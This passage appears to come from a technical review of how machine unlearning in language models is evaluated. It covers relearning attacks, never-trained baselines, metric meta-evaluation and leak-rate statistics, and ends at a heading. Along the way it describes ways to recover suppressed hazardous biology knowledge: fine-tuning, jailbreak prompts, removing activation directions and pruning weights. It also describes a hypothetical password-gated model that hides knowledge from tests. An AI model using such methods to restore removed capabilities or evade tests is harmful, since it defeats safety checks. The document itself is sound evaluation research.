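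Low recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. The test assumes that the facts in T and V are hidden in the same way, and Deeb and Roger expect it to fail if each fact is hidden in a separate part of the model. They tried to build a hard case by training one half of the layers to store birthdays and the other half to hide only certain people's birthdays. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and retraining brought it back to 83 per cent.

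Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, came closer to beating the test. They split the forget set into parts A, B and C. The model first unlearned A while training to keep B and C, then unlearned A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearned all three. With RMU, retraining on B restored C but not A, so a tester using B as T would have reported success if V was A and failure if V was C. Qian and colleagues therefore tested every combination of parts. They suspect that the layered method hides each part with a separate mechanism, so even the good result for A may be suppression. Fine-tuning on ordinary text also recovered more than fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, by 10 points on average when they retrained on later parts and tested earlier ones.

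Retraining a model on some facts may bring back other, independent facts because much of what unlearning damages is general, such as the concept of a capital. An attacker can repair that damage with other facts of the same kind. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" disrupted "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84 per cent as strongly. In their 50 test runs, retraining reversed only the unlearning done after the model's loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1 per cent. If this explanation is right, a recovery test finds old knowledge that the model had lost the means to express.

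Other methods have done better on tests of this kind. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports an attack that retrained a model on two of five forgotten topics. The model then correctly answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 steps, and 9 of 60 after 1,000. Without a comparison to a model that never saw the topics, we can't tell whether those nine answers came from remaining knowledge or guessing.

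Low recovery can also mean that the model is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning attacks on versions of Llama 3.1 that had unlearned WMDP. An RMU model regained 27 points of accuracy, while models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. A tester can check for this by fine-tuning the unlearned model on new, unrelated facts. If it can't learn those either, its failure to recover V is very little evidence that V was removed.

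### Attacking a model that never saw the data

Splitting the facts keeps the answers out of the attack data, but it doesn't stop a model from learning to guess better, as Phi-1.5 did on TOFU. The remedy is to run the same attack on a model that never saw the forget set. Suppose the scores after the attack are 64 per cent for the original model, 60 for the unlearned model and 40 for the never-trained one. The share of the gap that has returned is

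(60 − 40) / (64 − 40) = 20/24, or about 83 per cent.

Dividing 60 by 64 would give 94 per cent, but it would count answers that the attack could have taught any model as recovered knowledge. Sampling error also makes the corrected figure uncertain. With 314 questions per model across Deeb and Roger's two runs, and assuming independent errors, the true share could be anywhere from about 55 to 100 per cent.

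The never-trained model has to undergo the whole attack, with the same data, settings and number of steps. If the attack is long enough to teach that model the answers too, all three scores converge and the comparison fails. Comparing only how much each model's score rises can also mislead, because the models may start from different scores. When Xiao and colleagues compared unlearning methods, they dealt with this by matching models that had nearly the same accuracy before the attack.

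*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) applies the control to individual questions. It counts an answer as revived if its word-overlap score was below half the original model's before the attack and reaches half afterwards. The "excess revival" is the unlearned model's rate of revived answers minus the rate in a never-trained model after the same attack. If 40 per cent of answers revive in the unlearned model and 15 per cent in the never-trained one, the excess is 25 points. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) sets a similar standard for harmless training data, which ideally should not bring the forgotten text back in a retrained model.

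The clearest use of this control comes from image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made models forget 500 unusual photographs of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10. Several unlearning methods left accuracy on these photographs at around 50 per cent, about the same as in a model retrained without them. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the photographs did not change in the retrained model, but it rose to nearly 100 per cent in models unlearned with SCRUB, circuit breaking or random labels.

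The attack can't have taught the models to recognise those photographs. The retrained model had already learned from the retain set and still got about half of them wrong, so the other models' extra accuracy must have come from the forgotten photographs. The choice of photographs mattered because a retrained model classifies typical aeroplanes correctly without having seen them, which leaves no gap to measure.

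The models that recovered most had moved only a short distance from their original weights during unlearning. Methods that forced the weights further away resisted the attack better but lost some accuracy on new images.

Language models show similar recoveries. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore performance after RMU and another method, LLMU. This evidence is less conclusive because WMDP has no retrained model to put through the same training.

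### The same outputs from different weights

An unlearned model can match the outputs of an "oracle", a model trained without the unwanted material, and still differ from it under attack. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. In one experiment, they trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and an oracle of the same size on the English text alone. They then distilled the oracle into the bilingual model, which means they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities, using text in both languages, until the two models' outputs hardly differed. As a control, they distilled the oracle into a third model that started from random weights.

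All three models now behaved as though they knew no Korean. The researchers fine-tuned each on Korean text for 500 steps. The model that had once known Korean learned it much faster than the oracle, while the model that had started from random weights learned at about the oracle's speed. The same thing happened with models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

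The attack taught Korean to every model, so the only evidence that the bilingual model retained anything is its head start over the others, which must have come from its old weights. The experiment doesn't show whether those weights still stored Korean words and grammar or only general features that make Korean easier to learn. Another limitation is that the models were very small.

The result suggests a way to make unlearning last. Lee, Foote and colleagues first applied ordinary unlearning, then distilled the unlearned model into one with random weights, which relearned much more slowly. To save computation, they also tried distilling into a copy of the unlearned model with its weights partly replaced by noise. At its strongest setting, this method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 per cent of the computation.

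### A claim of removal and a claim of safety

A developer who claims that knowledge is gone from the weights has to show where any recovered answers came from. To check this, the tester should keep the answers out of the attack data and, where possible, run the same attack on a model that was never trained on that knowledge. If the developer instead claims that the weights are safe to release, they have to show how hard it would be for an adversary to end up with a dangerous model, whether by recovering old knowledge or by teaching it anew.

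The effort an attack takes is poor evidence of removal. A single birthplace takes only a few training steps to teach, so even a model that never learned it would "recover" it quickly. Deeb and Roger criticise tests of relearning time for this reason. Without a baseline, nobody can say how many steps indicate hidden knowledge. An attack can also take a lot of effort when the knowledge is intact. With a wider search for attack settings, Deeb and Roger recovered as much accuracy from a RepNoise model as they got by fine-tuning the original. A commenter on Roger's post describes a worse hypothetical case, in which a model shows its hazardous knowledge only when the prompt contains a password. If that model also resisted fine-tuning, even the test with T and V would give the false impression that the knowledge was gone.

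Attribution is just as poor a guide to the risk of release. Suppose that after an attack with public biology papers, the original model scores 64 per cent, the unlearned model 60 and the never-trained model 58. The adversary now has a model that scores 60 per cent, even though unlearning looks fairly good by attribution, with only a third of the remaining gap returned, (60 − 58) / (64 − 58). Minimal information injection is the wrong principle for this test, since adversaries will inject whatever they can find. The tester should give the attack all the data that a realistic adversary could collect, including text that contains the answers, and count the work of collecting it as part of the effort the attack requires. Separate questions are still needed to check that the attack has taught usable knowledge and not just the wording of the test.

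A reader commenting on Roger's post asks whether retraining on some of the facts is too harsh a test. Cutting everything about Harry Potter out of a model might leave a hole in the shape of that knowledge, which a little fine-tuning on the books might fill. The reply is that a hole so easy to fill gives little confidence that people misusing the model couldn't fill it too. That is a good answer about safety, but whether the knowledge was removed depends on what the model regains. If it regains only what a reader could infer from the new text, the attack taught it those facts. But if it also regains independent details that the text doesn't contain, the shape of the hole preserved them, so the information was never removed.

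The same reasoning applies to copyright and deletion requests. A tester might fine-tune an unlearned model on half of a novel and find that it can then recite passages from the other half. If a model that was never trained on the novel can't do this after the same fine-tuning, that is strong evidence that the unlearned model still stored those passages. If both models can recite a passage, perhaps because it repeats one from the first half, the result is little evidence that the passage was still in the unlearned model's weights.

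Release tests can also compare the unlearned model with a never-trained one, without subtracting the never-trained model's result. If the unlearned model takes 200 steps to reach a dangerous score and a never-trained one takes 5,000, better unlearning could still make the attack take much more training. If both take 200, removing more of the old knowledge would add almost no protection, and the developer would need another defence or have a reason not to release the weights. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require removing the knowledge, but they prefer to test for removal because direct tests tend to overestimate resistance to jailbreaks.

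## How are the metrics themselves tested?

*Meta-evaluation* means testing a metric on models already known to have or lack the knowledge being measured, to see how often the metric is wrong. A metric can miss knowledge that a model has, or indicate knowledge that it lacks, as when an answer's ROUGE score rises because the answer repeats words from the question.

Nobody knows exactly what an unlearned model still stores, so researchers test metrics indirectly. They train models with and without certain facts and check whether the metric distinguishes them, or they alter an unlearned model and check whether the score changes as it should.

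### Scores before and after a disturbance

Wang and colleagues recommended extraction strength, which depends on how much of a passage the tester must supply before the model completes it, after disturbing unlearned models in 2024. They compared it with ROUGE-L, exact memorisation, perplexity (which rises as the model finds the right answer less likely) and KL divergence (how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's). They scored 24 combinations of model, unlearning method and forget-set size on TOFU, then scored them again under four conditions:

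- Jailbreaking told the model to start its reply by claiming to know the answer, or not to apologise.
- Probing read the answer from middle layers through an added linear decoder.
- Relearning fine-tuned the model on the forget set for one pass.
- Token noise left the model alone and replaced 5 per cent of the tokens in the reference text with random ones.

For each metric, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the old and new scores, which is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line. Relearning lowered the correlations most. Extraction strength had the highest correlation under relearning and probing, while ROUGE had the lowest under relearning, jailbreaking and token noise.

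A high correlation shows that the models keep their order, which helps when comparing methods, but it is a poor measure of how much an attacker gains. If three models score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 before a jailbreak and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 after it, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though every score has more than doubled. A metric that measured only fluency could also get a high correlation without detecting any knowledge.

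The test also assumes that a disturbance changes the model's behaviour but not the knowledge stored in it. Relearning on the forget set breaks that assumption, so Wang and colleagues give more weight to jailbreaking and probing. But they trained their probe's decoder on all of TOFU, including the forgotten authors, so the decoder may have learned some of the answers itself.

### Two pools of models

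In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) added a test of *faithfulness*, meaning whether a metric detects knowledge at all. They trained 60 copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, only half of them on the facts about twenty TOFU authors.

The 30 models with the knowledge learned it from the original questions and answers, from paraphrases, or from biographies written by another language model. The other 30 trained on the retain set, either alone, with wrong answers about the twenty authors, or with biographies of real celebrities. Each of these six versions of the data yielded ten models, from five learning rates and two stopping points. This variety makes it harder for a metric to succeed by detecting the format of the training data.

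Faithfulness is the AUC, the chance that a random model with the knowledge scores higher than a random model without it:

AUC = (pairs in the right order + half the ties) / all pairs.

Suppose three models trained on Jaime Vasquez's data score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three trained without it score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each model in the first group with each in the second gives nine pairs, and only one is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect metric would get 1, and random guessing would get 0.5. Dorna and colleagues also find the cut-off that classifies the most models correctly. In this example, a cut-off of 0.35 gets five of the six right.

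*Robustness* asks whether a metric's low score still holds after someone changes the model. Dorna and colleagues started from about 400 unlearned models, made with eight methods. For each metric, they kept only the models that scored below its cut-off and had lost no more than 20 per cent of their general ability. They then fine-tuned these models on the forget set for one pass, and did the same to a retrained model:

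R = min(rise in the retrained model's score / rise in the unlearned model's score, 1).

If the retrained model's score rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and the unlearned model's from 0.1 to 0.5, R is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The unlearned model picked up the facts twice as fast, which suggests the metric failed to detect some knowledge left in the model.

The other change is quantisation to four bits, which adds no knowledge, so the score shouldn't rise:

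Q = min(score before / score after, 1).

*OpenUnlearning* prints this fraction upside down, which contradicts its description of the metric test. Lee, Kim and Jo ­give it as above. A rise from 0.10 to 0.25 gives a Q of 0.4. Dorna and colleagues also tried probing, but left it out because nearly every metric scored close to 1.

The robustness score is the harmonic mean of R and Q, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of robustness and faithfulness. The harmonic mean of two numbers a and b, 2ab/(a + b), is low if either number is low.

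| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE, paraphrased answer | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
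| Membership inference, ZLib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE after a jailbreak prompt | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Membership inference, Min-K | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Membership inference, loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Membership inference, Min-K++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

(ZLib divides the loss by the compressed size of the answer. The truth ratio here is the right answer's share of the combined probability of the right and wrong answers, so it rises with knowledge, unlike TOFU's original version.)

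Extraction strength ranks first because it doesn't score badly on any test. The truth ratio separates the two pools best but does poorly under relearning, while the probability of a paraphrased answer does well under relearning but separates the pools poorly. Three of the four membership tests separate the pools very well, yet quantisation often raises their scores, so Dorna and colleagues warn against relying on them alone.

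The overall score is a poor guide near the bottom of the table, because a metric that can't distinguish the pools has an AUC of 0.5, not zero. If such a metric were perfectly stable, its overall score would be 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, which is higher than the scores of two of the membership tests. Rescaling faithfulness so that an AUC of 0.5 counts as zero would fix this.

### Twenty metrics and a new formula

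Lee, Kim and Jo used the same design in 2026 to test their Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which measures whether the original model can still get an answer from the unlearned model's activations. They compared 20 metrics on TOFU, using another 30 models trained with the forget set, 30 trained without it, and 150 unlearned models.

They also changed the robustness formulas. Quantisation can damage a model's writing, which lowers its ROUGE score whatever it knows, and the old formula gives full marks for any fall. The new ones penalise changes in both directions:

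Q = 1 − |after − before| / (after + before)

R = 1 − |rise in unlearned − rise in retrained| / (|rise in unlearned| + |rise in retrained|).

A fall from 0.10 to 0.05 after quantisation scored 1 under the old formula and scores 0.67 under the new one. A rise from 0.10 to 0.25 scored 0.40 and now scores 0.57, so the new formula penalises the error that the old one was designed to catch less heavily.

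UDS had the highest overall score, 0.951, with 0.971 for faithfulness and 0.932 for robustness. The logit lens was next at 0.902, followed by extraction strength at 0.875, the highest score for a metric that uses only a model's output. CKA scored lowest, at 0.051. It compares how two models arrange the same texts internally, and even brief fine-tuning changes that arrangement.

The truth ratio, which ranked third of twelve metrics in *OpenUnlearning*, fell to ninth among the same twelve. The new formula can't explain all of the changes. Lee, Kim and Jo attribute ROUGE's low relearning score to unlearned models that recover too fast. The new formula is more lenient in that case, yet the score fell from 0.48 to 0.20. Much of that drop probably comes from the choice of unlearned models, which also differed.

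The team that designed UDS ran this comparison and chose the formula, so the result needs an independent check. However, UDS also had the highest faithfulness, which doesn't depend on the formula. UDS had the advantage of using a retrained model as a reference, but seven of the other metrics used one too, and it didn't help the membership tests. The loss-based test scored 0.891 with the reference and 0.902 without it. Extraction strength has broader support because it ranked first among the output-based metrics in all three studies, none of which came from the team that devised it.

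Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that developers could use UDS instead of running quantisation and relearning tests, because UDS changes so little under both. This doesn't follow for a developer who plans to release the weights. By their own account, one pass of fine-tuning can bring the answers back while hardly changing the deeper knowledge that UDS measures. An attacker wants the answers, so a stable UDS can't replace a relearning curve.

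### A different winner for image-and-text models

*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of test to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Of 13 metrics, BLEU, a word-overlap score from machine translation, scored highest overall (0.950), followed by ROUGE-L (0.921). The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test behind Forget Quality had the highest faithfulness (0.991) but was less robust.

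Scores on fill-in-the-blank and classification questions hardly moved when the model changed (robustness above 0.95), but they also hardly differed between models that knew the facts and models that didn't (faithfulness of 0.63 and 0.60, respectively).

The membership tests were less robust to relearning than to quantisation. The loss-based test, for example, scored 0.988 after quantisation and 0.703 after relearning. In *OpenUnlearning*, most of these tests had been less robust to quantisation than to relearning.

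Seven metrics appear in all three studies, though some details of their definitions differ. The table compares their relearning scores.

| Metric | Dorna and colleagues | Lee, Kim and Jo | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Truth ratio | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Probability | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Membership inference, loss | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference, ZLib | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
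| Membership inference, Min-K | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Membership inference, Min-K++ | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

ROUGE and the truth ratio went from unreliable to nearly perfect when the model and the data changed, so a developer can't assume that a metric's rank will hold in a new setting. Chen and colleagues caution that overlap scores may depend on how closely a model's answers match the wording of the reference. BLEU's top ranking doesn't conflict with the earlier results for extraction strength, because neither text study included BLEU and the image study didn't include extraction strength.

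### What the robustness score assumes

Suppose a model never gives customers Vasquez's birthplace and has a ROUGE score near zero. A tester then fine-tunes it on the forget set, the model starts giving the birthplace, and its ROUGE score jumps. Both scores were correct, because fine-tuning changed the model. The robustness score still counts the jump against ROUGE if a retrained model would have learned the answer more slowly.

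A metric scores well if its low values predict that a model will be slow to relearn. Such a metric is useful to someone about to release the weights. It may also help an outside auditor, who, as Dorna and colleagues point out, may not have the weights needed for a relearning test. It matters much less for a chatbot whose customers can't fine-tune it. ROUGE after a jailbreak prompt ranked ninth of twelve in *OpenUnlearning*, although it is closer to what an API customer could do than most of the metrics above it. Quantisation is more relevant to an API, since a provider may serve a quantised model to save money, but that provider can run the metric on the quantised model.

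Faithfulness also assumes a particular goal for unlearning. Some of the models that count as having the knowledge learned it only from paraphrases or biographies. A good metric for hazardous knowledge should flag these models, but a good copyright metric should not if they can't reproduce the protected wording. *OpenUnlearning* would give the copyright metric a lower faithfulness score for this, even though the metric is correct for copyright.

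### Small models, invented authors and all-or-nothing pools

Both text studies that used pools worked with a 1-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on facts from TOFU. None of the three pool studies tested metrics on hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining.

None of the 60 pool models in *OpenUnlearning* had undergone unlearning. The pools show whether a metric can distinguish a model that learned the facts from one that never did, but not whether it can distinguish suppression from removal. The ranking depends on the robustness tests for that, and nobody knows how much of the knowledge each model in those tests still stores.

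The models in the pools were also trained on either all of the forget set or none of it. Lee, Kim and Jo found that a UDS of 0.77 best separates the two pools, and suggest using it as a threshold for calling a model erased. But models trained without half of the forget set score about 0.5, so if the scale is roughly linear, a model could pass at 0.77 while keeping nearly a quarter of the facts. That threshold may be good enough for sorting models, but not for protecting the people whose records remain.

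Small differences in the tables mean little. With 30 models in each pool, an AUC of 0.92 has a margin of error of about 0.07, treating the models as independent. Comparisons between metrics are somewhat more precise because every metric scores the same models. Results still vary between studies, and exact memorisation, for example, had a faithfulness of 0.90 in *OpenUnlearning* and 0.82 in the 2026 comparison.

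### When a metric becomes the target

The meta-evaluations used models from ordinary unlearning methods, which weren't designed to score well on a particular metric. A developer who trains a model to score well on a metric can make that metric useless. For example, one wrong word at the end of a passage reduces extraction strength to zero, so training a model to make only that mistake would give a perfect score while leaving nearly all of the text memorized. Similarly, training that fills the activations with noise could raise the UDS.

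Metrics can mislead even when they are used only to choose between finished models. Dorna and colleagues tried up to 27 settings for each of eight unlearning methods and chose the best settings by combining general ability with a forgetting score based on four of the metrics in their table. When they ranked the methods on the same two measures, gradient ascent with retain training came first with 0.87. Its forgetting score was 0.97, while a retrained model's was only 0.31, because a model that never saw the data can still guess some of the words. The same formula would have given the retrained model only about 0.47 overall, even though the gradient ascent model had forgotten too much.

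When membership inference was added to the ranking, with the retrained model as the standard, gradient ascent with retain training fell from first place to last, with a score of 0.009, and SimNPO came first. A developer should therefore keep at least one metric out of both training and model selection, and aim for the retrained model's score rather than the lowest possible one.

### What a ranking can support

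These rankings can help a developer choose a metric for one use, but they don't show that any one metric is best for every use. A developer preparing to release a text model could reasonably prefer extraction strength to ROUGE as an early warning, because extraction strength did better under relearning in all three text studies. That result doesn't show which metric better matches a court's idea of a copy, or which would reveal that a patient's record was in the training data.

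A developer can also run a small meta-evaluation for its own use. For copyright, it could train one pool of models on the protected text and another on summaries of it, so that a good metric would have to respond to wording rather than plot. Dorna and colleagues report that experiments with their smallest model take about 15 minutes and 20 gigabytes of graphics memory, so training dozens of such models is feasible.

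Metrics for hazardous knowledge are harder to test, because the pools of models would have to differ in their pretraining data. The filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* are a rare example of models that differ this way. Running the WMDP metrics on them would show how well each metric separates a model trained on the hazardous documents from one whose training data mostly excluded them.

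## How should a metric be chosen and reported for a given use?

A developer should decide what to claim before choosing a metric. "We removed hazardous biology from the model" is too vague to test. "A customer with 1,000 queries can't get our service to answer more than 35 per cent of these questions" is specific enough, because it gives the adversary's goal, access and budget. The whole procedure has seven steps:

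1. State the claim in one sentence. It can be about what people can get out of the model, what the weights still store, or how much work it takes to restore the knowledge.
2. Name the adversary's goal, access and budget.
3. Choose a metric that measures that adversary's success.
4. Choose a reference score to compare with.
5. Set the pass mark before testing.
6. Attack the model in ways that suit its unlearning method, and adjust the attacks as results come in.
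7. Report the worst result together with the average.

The third step depends on the adversary's goal. Shankar and colleagues describe a side effect of NPO called the squeezing effect. A model's probabilities must add up to 1, so making one answer less likely makes others more likely, and with NPO these include paraphrases of the forgotten answer. A shift to paraphrases would count as progress on a word-overlap score. That is appropriate for a publisher worried about copying, but a developer worried about misuse needs a metric based on meaning.

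Chance accuracy works as a reference only for multiple-choice questions. The original model's score shows how much there was to remove. The score of a model retrained without the data, or never trained on it, shows how well a model does without that data, provided it goes through the same attack.

For misuse, the developer should also consider what adversaries can get elsewhere. In its draft guidance *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the US standards agency NIST asks developers to assess *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to that of existing tools. For example, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Other leading open models did about as well on a test of practical biology knowledge, according to Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). OpenAI still concluded in its report that the release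 could add new biological capabilities, so similar scores on one test don't prove that the marginal risk is zero.

Testers should set the pass mark before they see the scores, because otherwise they can always choose one that the model passes. The mark should also be stricter than the level the developer considers dangerous, because real attackers may do better than the testers. If a score of 45 per cent would be dangerous, the developer might set the maximum passing score at 35 per cent.

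The best attack depends on how the developer unlearned the model. When Fan and colleagues compared twelve methods on WMDP's biology questions, NPO and similar methods generally resisted fine-tuning on forget-set data better than methods like RMU, but NPO was worse than RMU at resisting fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. An attacker who studies the unlearned model can also target its weak points. Shankar and colleagues describe an attack by Łucki's team that removed certain directions from a model's activations, without changing any weights, and raised its biology accuracy to 64.7 per cent, about the same as the original model's 64.4 per cent. The same team found that only 0.9 to 2.4 per cent of the weights were responsible for the whole effect of unlearning. Pruning them raised accuracy by at least 10 points for every method tested.

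### Five common uses

| Use | Adversary's access | Main metric | Reference | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse through an API | Text from the whole service, including its filters | Highest leak rate across adaptive prompts and repeated samples | Never-trained model given the same prompts | That the weights are safe to release |
| Verbatim text | Text; token probabilities if the claim covers the weights | Near-copies from ordinary prompts; probabilistic extraction from the bare model | Retrained model, or similar passages published after training | That the model has forgotten the content |
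| Personal data | Output probabilities, and perhaps the old model | Membership inference for each record, plus attempts to extract personal facts | Several retrained models | That a stronger attack would fail, or that the developer deleted the data |
| Open-weight release | Full weights and any data the adversary can collect | Best score within the attack budget, over several attacks and seeds | Never-trained model after the same attack; models already available | That the model resists larger budgets or new attacks |
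| Audit of a removal claim | Weights, original model and forget set | Recovery of facts that the attack data don't reveal | Never-trained model after the same attack | That the model is safe to release |

One model may face several threats, and the developer should test for each separately. For example, a hospital's chatbot could leak patient records through its replies now and through stolen weights later.

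The personal-data row is the hardest to apply to a large language model. Qiu and colleagues report that many researchers consider membership inference unsuitable there because it usually requires training many extra models for comparison. A developer who can't do this for pretraining data should make a narrower claim, such as that a named set of extraction attacks failed.

### How the cyber-defence survey differs

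Shankar and colleagues have a similar table, but theirs is organized by type of content and gives each type a minimum depth of unlearning: true forgetting for hazardous knowledge, weakened representations for personal data, and suppression for copyrighted text.

The two tables differ most on hazardous knowledge. If the developer keeps the weights private, suppression that survives hostile prompts can be enough. Shankar and colleagues come closer to this view in their text, where they call for true forgetting when adversaries may have access to the model, but their table omits this condition. If the developer releases the weights, even true forgetting may not be enough, because an attacker might teach the model the dangerous material in an afternoon.

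For copyright, Shankar and colleagues assume an adversary who sends prompts. That fits a dispute about a chatbot's replies, but the Munich rulings treat the weights as a possible copy, and suppression doesn't change what the weights contain. For personal data, Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that weakened representations only make attacks harder. A person who has asked for deletion needs to know whether an attack can still identify their record, which requires comparing the unlearned model with retrained models.

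Shankar and colleagues' table also covers hallucinations and backdoors. Hallucinations are false statements the model makes up, so there is usually no training example to remove, and they consider unlearning poorly suited to them. They list the adversary's access as white-box for backdoors planted in the training data, but someone who knows the trigger may only need to type it into a chatbot. A developer who also knows the trigger can test whether it still works, but otherwise thousands of clean replies to other prompts are very little evidence that the backdoor is gone.

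### One model and three claims

Suppose a model scored 64 per cent on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions before unlearning. Afterwards, it scores 27 per cent on the original questions and 45 per cent under the most successful of ten prompt attacks. After 100 steps of fine-tuning on related public text, it scores 60 per cent.

| Score | Claim about API customers | Claim about released weights | Claim of removal |
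|---|---|---|---|
| 27 per cent | Customers who ask these questions as written get answers no better than guesses | The model gives little away before any attack | Fits both removal and suppression |
| 45 per cent | A known prompt attack gets well above chance | An attacker can get this far without training | Evidence against removal if a never-trained model scores much lower with the same prompts |
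| 60 per cent | No direct evidence, but a reason to try more prompts | 100 steps undo nearly all of the unlearning's effect on this test | Evidence against removal if a never-trained model scores much lower after the same training |

If the developer set a maximum score of 35 per cent for the API, the model fails despite the 27 per cent result, because customers can use the attack that scored 45 per cent. The failure would be less serious if that attack required the weights, for instance to search for an effective string of tokens. The developer should then repeat the test using only the access customers have. If the service has filters, the developer should also repeat the test with them switched on, since the service may pass even though the model alone doesn't.

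A model fails the release test if it scores 60 per cent after 100 steps of the attack and the highest acceptable score at that budget is 40 per cent. A low score after 100 steps would not be enough to pass, since an attacker can easily run thousands. The developer should also run the same attack on a model that was never trained on the material to be unlearned. If that model reaches 59 per cent, better unlearning would hardly help, and the developer would need another argument for release, such as the availability of equally capable models.

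An auditor checking for removal also needs this comparison, to tell whether the unlearned model kept the knowledge or learned it again from fine-tuning. If the never-trained model scores 28 per cent with the attack prompts and 35 after fine-tuning, most of the unlearned model's recovered answers must come from knowledge it still had. If the never-trained model reaches 59 after fine-tuning, the training probably taught both models the answers. The unlearned model's score of 60 is then almost no evidence about removal, and the auditor has to rely on the prompt attack or design a cleaner test.

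NIST recommends finding the lowest level of access at which testers can reach a set goal. Here, prompts are enough to reach a score of 40 per cent, but tests so far have reached 50 per cent only by fine-tuning. These scores don't measure whether the model can recite a novel or whether its training data included a particular patient.

### How much a clean result shows

Suppose a tester sends 300 prompts, drawn independently from a large collection, and finds no leaks. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5 per cent gives

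p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1 per cent.

If 300 trials produce no leaks, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the leak rate is below about 1 per cent. For any run without leaks, this upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 leak-free trials. If the tester finds three leaks in 300 trials, the observed rate is 1 per cent but the upper bound is about 2.6 per cent.

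A leak rate of 1 per cent can still matter. A service that receives 10,000 prompts a day like those in the test could leak 100 times a day, even though the test found no leaks.

The bound also applies only to prompts like the ones in the collection. If those were all plain questions in English, it doesn't cover role-play or prompts in German. An adversary looks for whatever the tester left out, so testers should report an adaptive attack as well, even when ordinary prompts give a clean result.

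The trials must also be independent, and repeated replies to one prompt may not be. In the worst case, 300 replies to 30 prompts count as only 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 9.5 per cent. The tester should therefore report the number of different prompts as well as the number of replies.

A test that allows no leaks can also fail a model that meets the standard. If the standard is a leak rate below 1 per cent, a model with a true rate of 0.5 per cent has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a leak. With 1,000 trials, the tester can allow up to four leaks at the same level of confidence, and the model's chance of passing doubles to 44 per cent.

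### Worst cases, seeds and cost

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) proposes the metric Max-JB, a model's highest accuracy under any of a varied set of jailbreaks. The paper reports it beside the ordinary WMDP and MMLU scores, so readers see both typical and worst results. It presents Max-JB as a more thorough test of removal, though a low score shows only that these jailbreaks failed.

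As with repeated sampling, the tester should also take the best score across the same attacks on the reference model, because some attacks will succeed by luck. If a model only guesses, the best of ten independent attacks would score about 27 per cent on 1,273 four-option questions. Counting a question as leaked if any attack gets it right would inflate the result much more, because at least one of ten independent guesses would be right 94 per cent of the time.

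Seeds matter in two places. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) found that researchers often train one model, unlearn it several times with different seeds, and average the results. In its experiments on image classifiers, a single trained model could give an unrepresentative picture of an unlearning method, and extra unlearning runs couldn't make up for this. If a is the typical variation between trained models and b the variation between unlearning runs, the standard error for m trained models with k unlearning runs each is

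√(a²/m + b²/(mk)).

Suppose a metric's standard deviation is 4 points between trained models and 4 points between unlearning runs on the same model. Unlearning one model 100 times gives a standard error of 4.0 points. Unlearning ten models ten times each takes the same number of unlearning runs and reduces the standard error to 1.3 points, but requires training nine more models.

A claim about an unlearning method requires testing several trained models. A company about to release one particular model needs to test that model, so it should spend its budget on running attacks with different seeds rather than on training more models.

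NIST suggests starting with cheap automated tests and moving to more expensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying. This makes sense for an ordinary model, because one that fails an easy biology exam probably can't help much with actual biology work. It works less well after unlearning, which often trains a model specifically to fail such exams. A developer can save money by first running the cheapest attack that could disprove the claim. If the claim is about open weights, a short fine-tuning run may disprove it right away, making the expensive tests unnecessary.

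### Why an average can pick the wrong model

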